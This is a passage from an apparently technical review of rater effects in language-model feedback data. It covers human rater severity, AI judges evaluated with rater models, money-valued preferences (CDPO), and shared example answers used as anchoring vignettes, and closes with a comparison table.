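
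Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss comparisons, which are affected only by changes in a rater's taste. Changes in severity also affect unpaired ratings, as when an examiner grows harsher during the week.

When Raj fitted the lines to the first 80% of the PRISM ratings and predicted the last 20%, the error was still 7.55% lower than with a single line. People's offsets must therefore have stayed fairly stable. But no one in this sample gave more than 144 ratings, so we can infer little from this result about people who label answers full-time for months.

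### AI judges as raters

AI judges make linkage easy, because a developer can have every judge score every answer. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten language models and two certified examiners each scored the same 120 essays from 0 to 6. The essays came from thirty American students of Chinese, who wrote four each.

The two examiners agreed moderately to strongly, with weighted kappas between 0.57 and 0.87 depending on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with them ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, and Gemini 2.0's from 0.13 to 0.72. Both models are now old, and Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) caution in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, the published version of the study, that the sample is too small to rank them.

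Kappa also mixes severity with unreliability, and this is a good reason to fit a rater model. Suppose a judge always gives exactly one mark less than the examiner. If the marks have a variance of 1, the judge's weighted kappa is 1 − 1/(1 + 1 + 1²), or 0.67, which is below the 0.7 that Jiao and colleagues cite as the minimum for automated scoring. A developer who selects judges by kappa alone may therefore reject this one, even though adding one mark to each of its scores would correct it.

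Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat different versions of one judge's prompt as different raters. They made three trivial variants of each prompt, one with typos, one with added line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model in which the original and its variants share each item's latent quality but have their own thresholds and discrimination.

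A judge passed if it met two conditions. At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between items, not uncertainty. Among items that received the same score, the variance in estimated quality could differ by no more than about 10% between versions of the prompt. None of the seven judges, which were models from 2024 and 2025, passed on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on coherence.

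The second condition can miss a change in severity. If a typo made a judge take one mark off every item, the same items would still share a score, so the variance within each group would not change and the judge would pass. The change would show up in the thresholds, which this measure doesn't use.

A judge can also rate consistently but measure the wrong thing. On image tasks, 80% to 96% of the variance in estimated quality reflected differences between items. But in one image-editing task, the judges' quality estimates did not rise steadily with the human scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges were evaluating something different from what people evaluated. The judges' estimates of summary coherence did rise with human scores, though at different rates, which a slope and an offset could correct.

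Ba and colleagues combine several judges with several versions of the prompt. Their model gives each judge a discrimination, a general leaning towards one of the two options, and a sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. It then flags a verdict as risky for any of three reasons:

- The panel has no clear favourite.
- A judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' responses predict.
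- Changing the order or the instructions would change the judges' probabilities a lot.

On MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong on 6.2% of the items in the half that this method ranked safest, compared with 9.3% in the half that the Dawid–Skene model ranked safest. A developer could train on the safe labels and send the rest to people. This method's latent quality is still the panel's consensus, so a mistake that all the judges make confidently, whatever the order or wording, would still look safe. Neither Ba and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues trained a model on the labels.

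### What an improvement is worth in money

All these corrections aim to put ratings on a common scale. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers also need to know how much each improvement matters, and that ordinary comparisons can't show this.

The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 answers a medical question correctly, while model 2 makes a dangerous mistake, but model 2 writes the better birthday poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any algorithm that sees only this kind of data, no matter how much of it, must choose the same model for both developers and will therefore be wrong for one of them.

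This argument is valid but narrower than the paper's claim that ordinal feedback is not enough, because the theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. We could also ask the developers whether they would rather correct the medical mistake or improve the poem. Their answers would be ordinal, but enough such choices would reveal the relative weights, just as the standard gamble obtains a numerical utility from a series of choices.

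The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose the improved answer. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Good/bad labels have the same limitation. If everyone rejects both a dangerous answer and a dull poem, and approves the better version of each, the labels don't show which improvement matters more.

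For over 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Money anchors the scale's unit but not its zero point, which doesn't affect which model is best.

The raters didn't actually pay. If they exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the relative weights would still be right, but people may exaggerate more for improvements that sound important. Some of the data may also be damaged. In the paper's example of a valuable improvement, the worse answer is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message.

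The training method, CDPO, modifies DPO to make β times the gap between the two implied rewards match the money value, instead of always widening the gap. An improvement worth $5 therefore gets five times the gap of one worth $1.

### What the money experiments found

On held-out pairs, CDPO predicted the money values with a squared error 56% lower than DPO's. This comparison favours CDPO, because it had trained on money values and DPO hadn't. Squared error also penalises predictions in the wrong unit. If two improvements are worth 1 and 2, and DPO's gaps are 2 and 4, the proportions are right but the mean squared error is 2.5. Unless DPO's gaps were converted to the same unit, we can't tell how much of the 56% reflects better predictions of relative value. A correlation would be more informative because it doesn't depend on the unit.

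A smaller experiment provides better evidence because its raters judged whole models. Raters compared two models that differed on three prompts, gave choices and money values for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the rater was indifferent in 12 of these and agreed with CDPO in 32 of the other 36. Money values therefore seem to carry information that choices lack, at least when the same person gives both the values and the overall preference.

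Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the money values. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of the time, and a version trained with DPO won 3.8%. They describe this as almost 55% more wins. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so the 2.1-point difference has a standard error of roughly 1.4 and could be due to chance.

Other results suggest that CDPO changed which kinds of pairs the model got right more than it changed overall accuracy. The model trained with CDPO favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 51.1% for DPO. It did better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). CDPO is meant to produce this shift, but the gain on substance is small.

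To combine the five raters, Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation. If Anna's values have a standard deviation of $5 and Ben's have one of $1, then $5 from Anna counts as much as $1 from Ben. This also assumes that they saw similar pairs, care equally about good answers and differ only in how they think about money. If Anna's pairs contained factual errors and Ben's differed only in style, the division makes Ben's stylistic preferences count as much as Anna's corrections, which measuring values in money was supposed to prevent.

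The paper justifies the division with a theorem that multiplying all utilities by a constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem covers one constant for all the data, not a different one for each rater. Assigning pairs at random would give raters similar mixes of pairs, but it wouldn't show whether Anna and Ben care equally.

These money values are also paired, so a rater's severity cancels. For an unpaired version, a developer could ask raters what a single answer is worth compared with getting no answer. That would give the scale a zero as well as a unit, so two dangerous answers might be worth −$50 and −$40. But differences in severity between raters would no longer cancel.

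### Shared example answers as vignettes

Developers could estimate severity more directly by having every rater score the same few example answers. These would work like anchoring vignettes in a survey, or like the benchmark scripts that every marker at an exam board rates.

Response consistency is more plausible here than in a health survey, where people judge themselves and strangers, because a paid rater scores the examples and the other answers in the same way. Users may be stricter about answers they need themselves than about answers to other people's questions, so examples would suit paid raters better.

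Vignette equivalence is harder to achieve. An example that a beginner finds helpful may seem shallow to an expert, and the correction would wrongly treat this as a difference in severity. Clear-cut examples, such as a correct sum and an incorrect one, reduce the role of taste. But if every rater gives them 100 and 0, a developer can't learn from them how raters use the middle of the scale. That would require several examples of middling quality on different topics, so that differences in taste may average out.

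Raj's estimates for PRISM suggest how many examples each rater would need. The offsets have a variance of 115.7, and individual scores differ from their predicted values by about 23.5 points. With five examples, the variance of the error in a rater's offset would be 23.5²/5, or about 110. Partial pooling would give the rater's own estimate a weight of 115.7/(115.7 + 110), or 51%. With 20 examples, the weight would rise to 81%. These weights are probably too low, because the average score for each example would be well known and much of the 23.5 points comes from the reward model's errors.

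One could test the idea by estimating each rater's offset from the examples alone and using it to correct that rater's other scores. Severity doesn't affect direct comparisons, so one could then check whether the corrected scores predict those comparisons better than the raw scores do.

| Method | Data needed | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity correction | Rater IDs and overlap between raters | Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish got a new ranking of 19 systems, but from separate models | Fit one joint model before trusting the ranking; untested in training |
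| Slope and offset per rater | Rater IDs, at least five scores per rater, and a reward model | 5.9–8.6% lower error on PRISM, mostly from offsets | Predicts scores better; can't repair a reward model's wrong ranking |
| Reliability weights | Rater IDs, with repeated or overlapping labels | Better inferred labels for items with a right answer | Reasonable for factual tasks; risky for matters of taste |
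| Checks for drift | Rater IDs, dates and repeated items | Offsets still helped to predict later PRISM scores | Cheap to run; the size of the problem is unknown |
| Rater models for AI judges | Several judges or prompts for each item | No judge passed on every criterion; 6.2% errors among the safest MMLU verdicts | Useful for finding unstable judges; can miss shared mistakes |
| Money values | Pairs of answers and stated amounts | Better choice between models in a small test; unclear gain on Arena-Hard | Promising for weighing prompts against each other; untested on single answers |
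| Shared example answers | The same examples scored by every rater | Long use in exams, mixed results in surveys | The simplest source of linkage for paid raters; untested in training |
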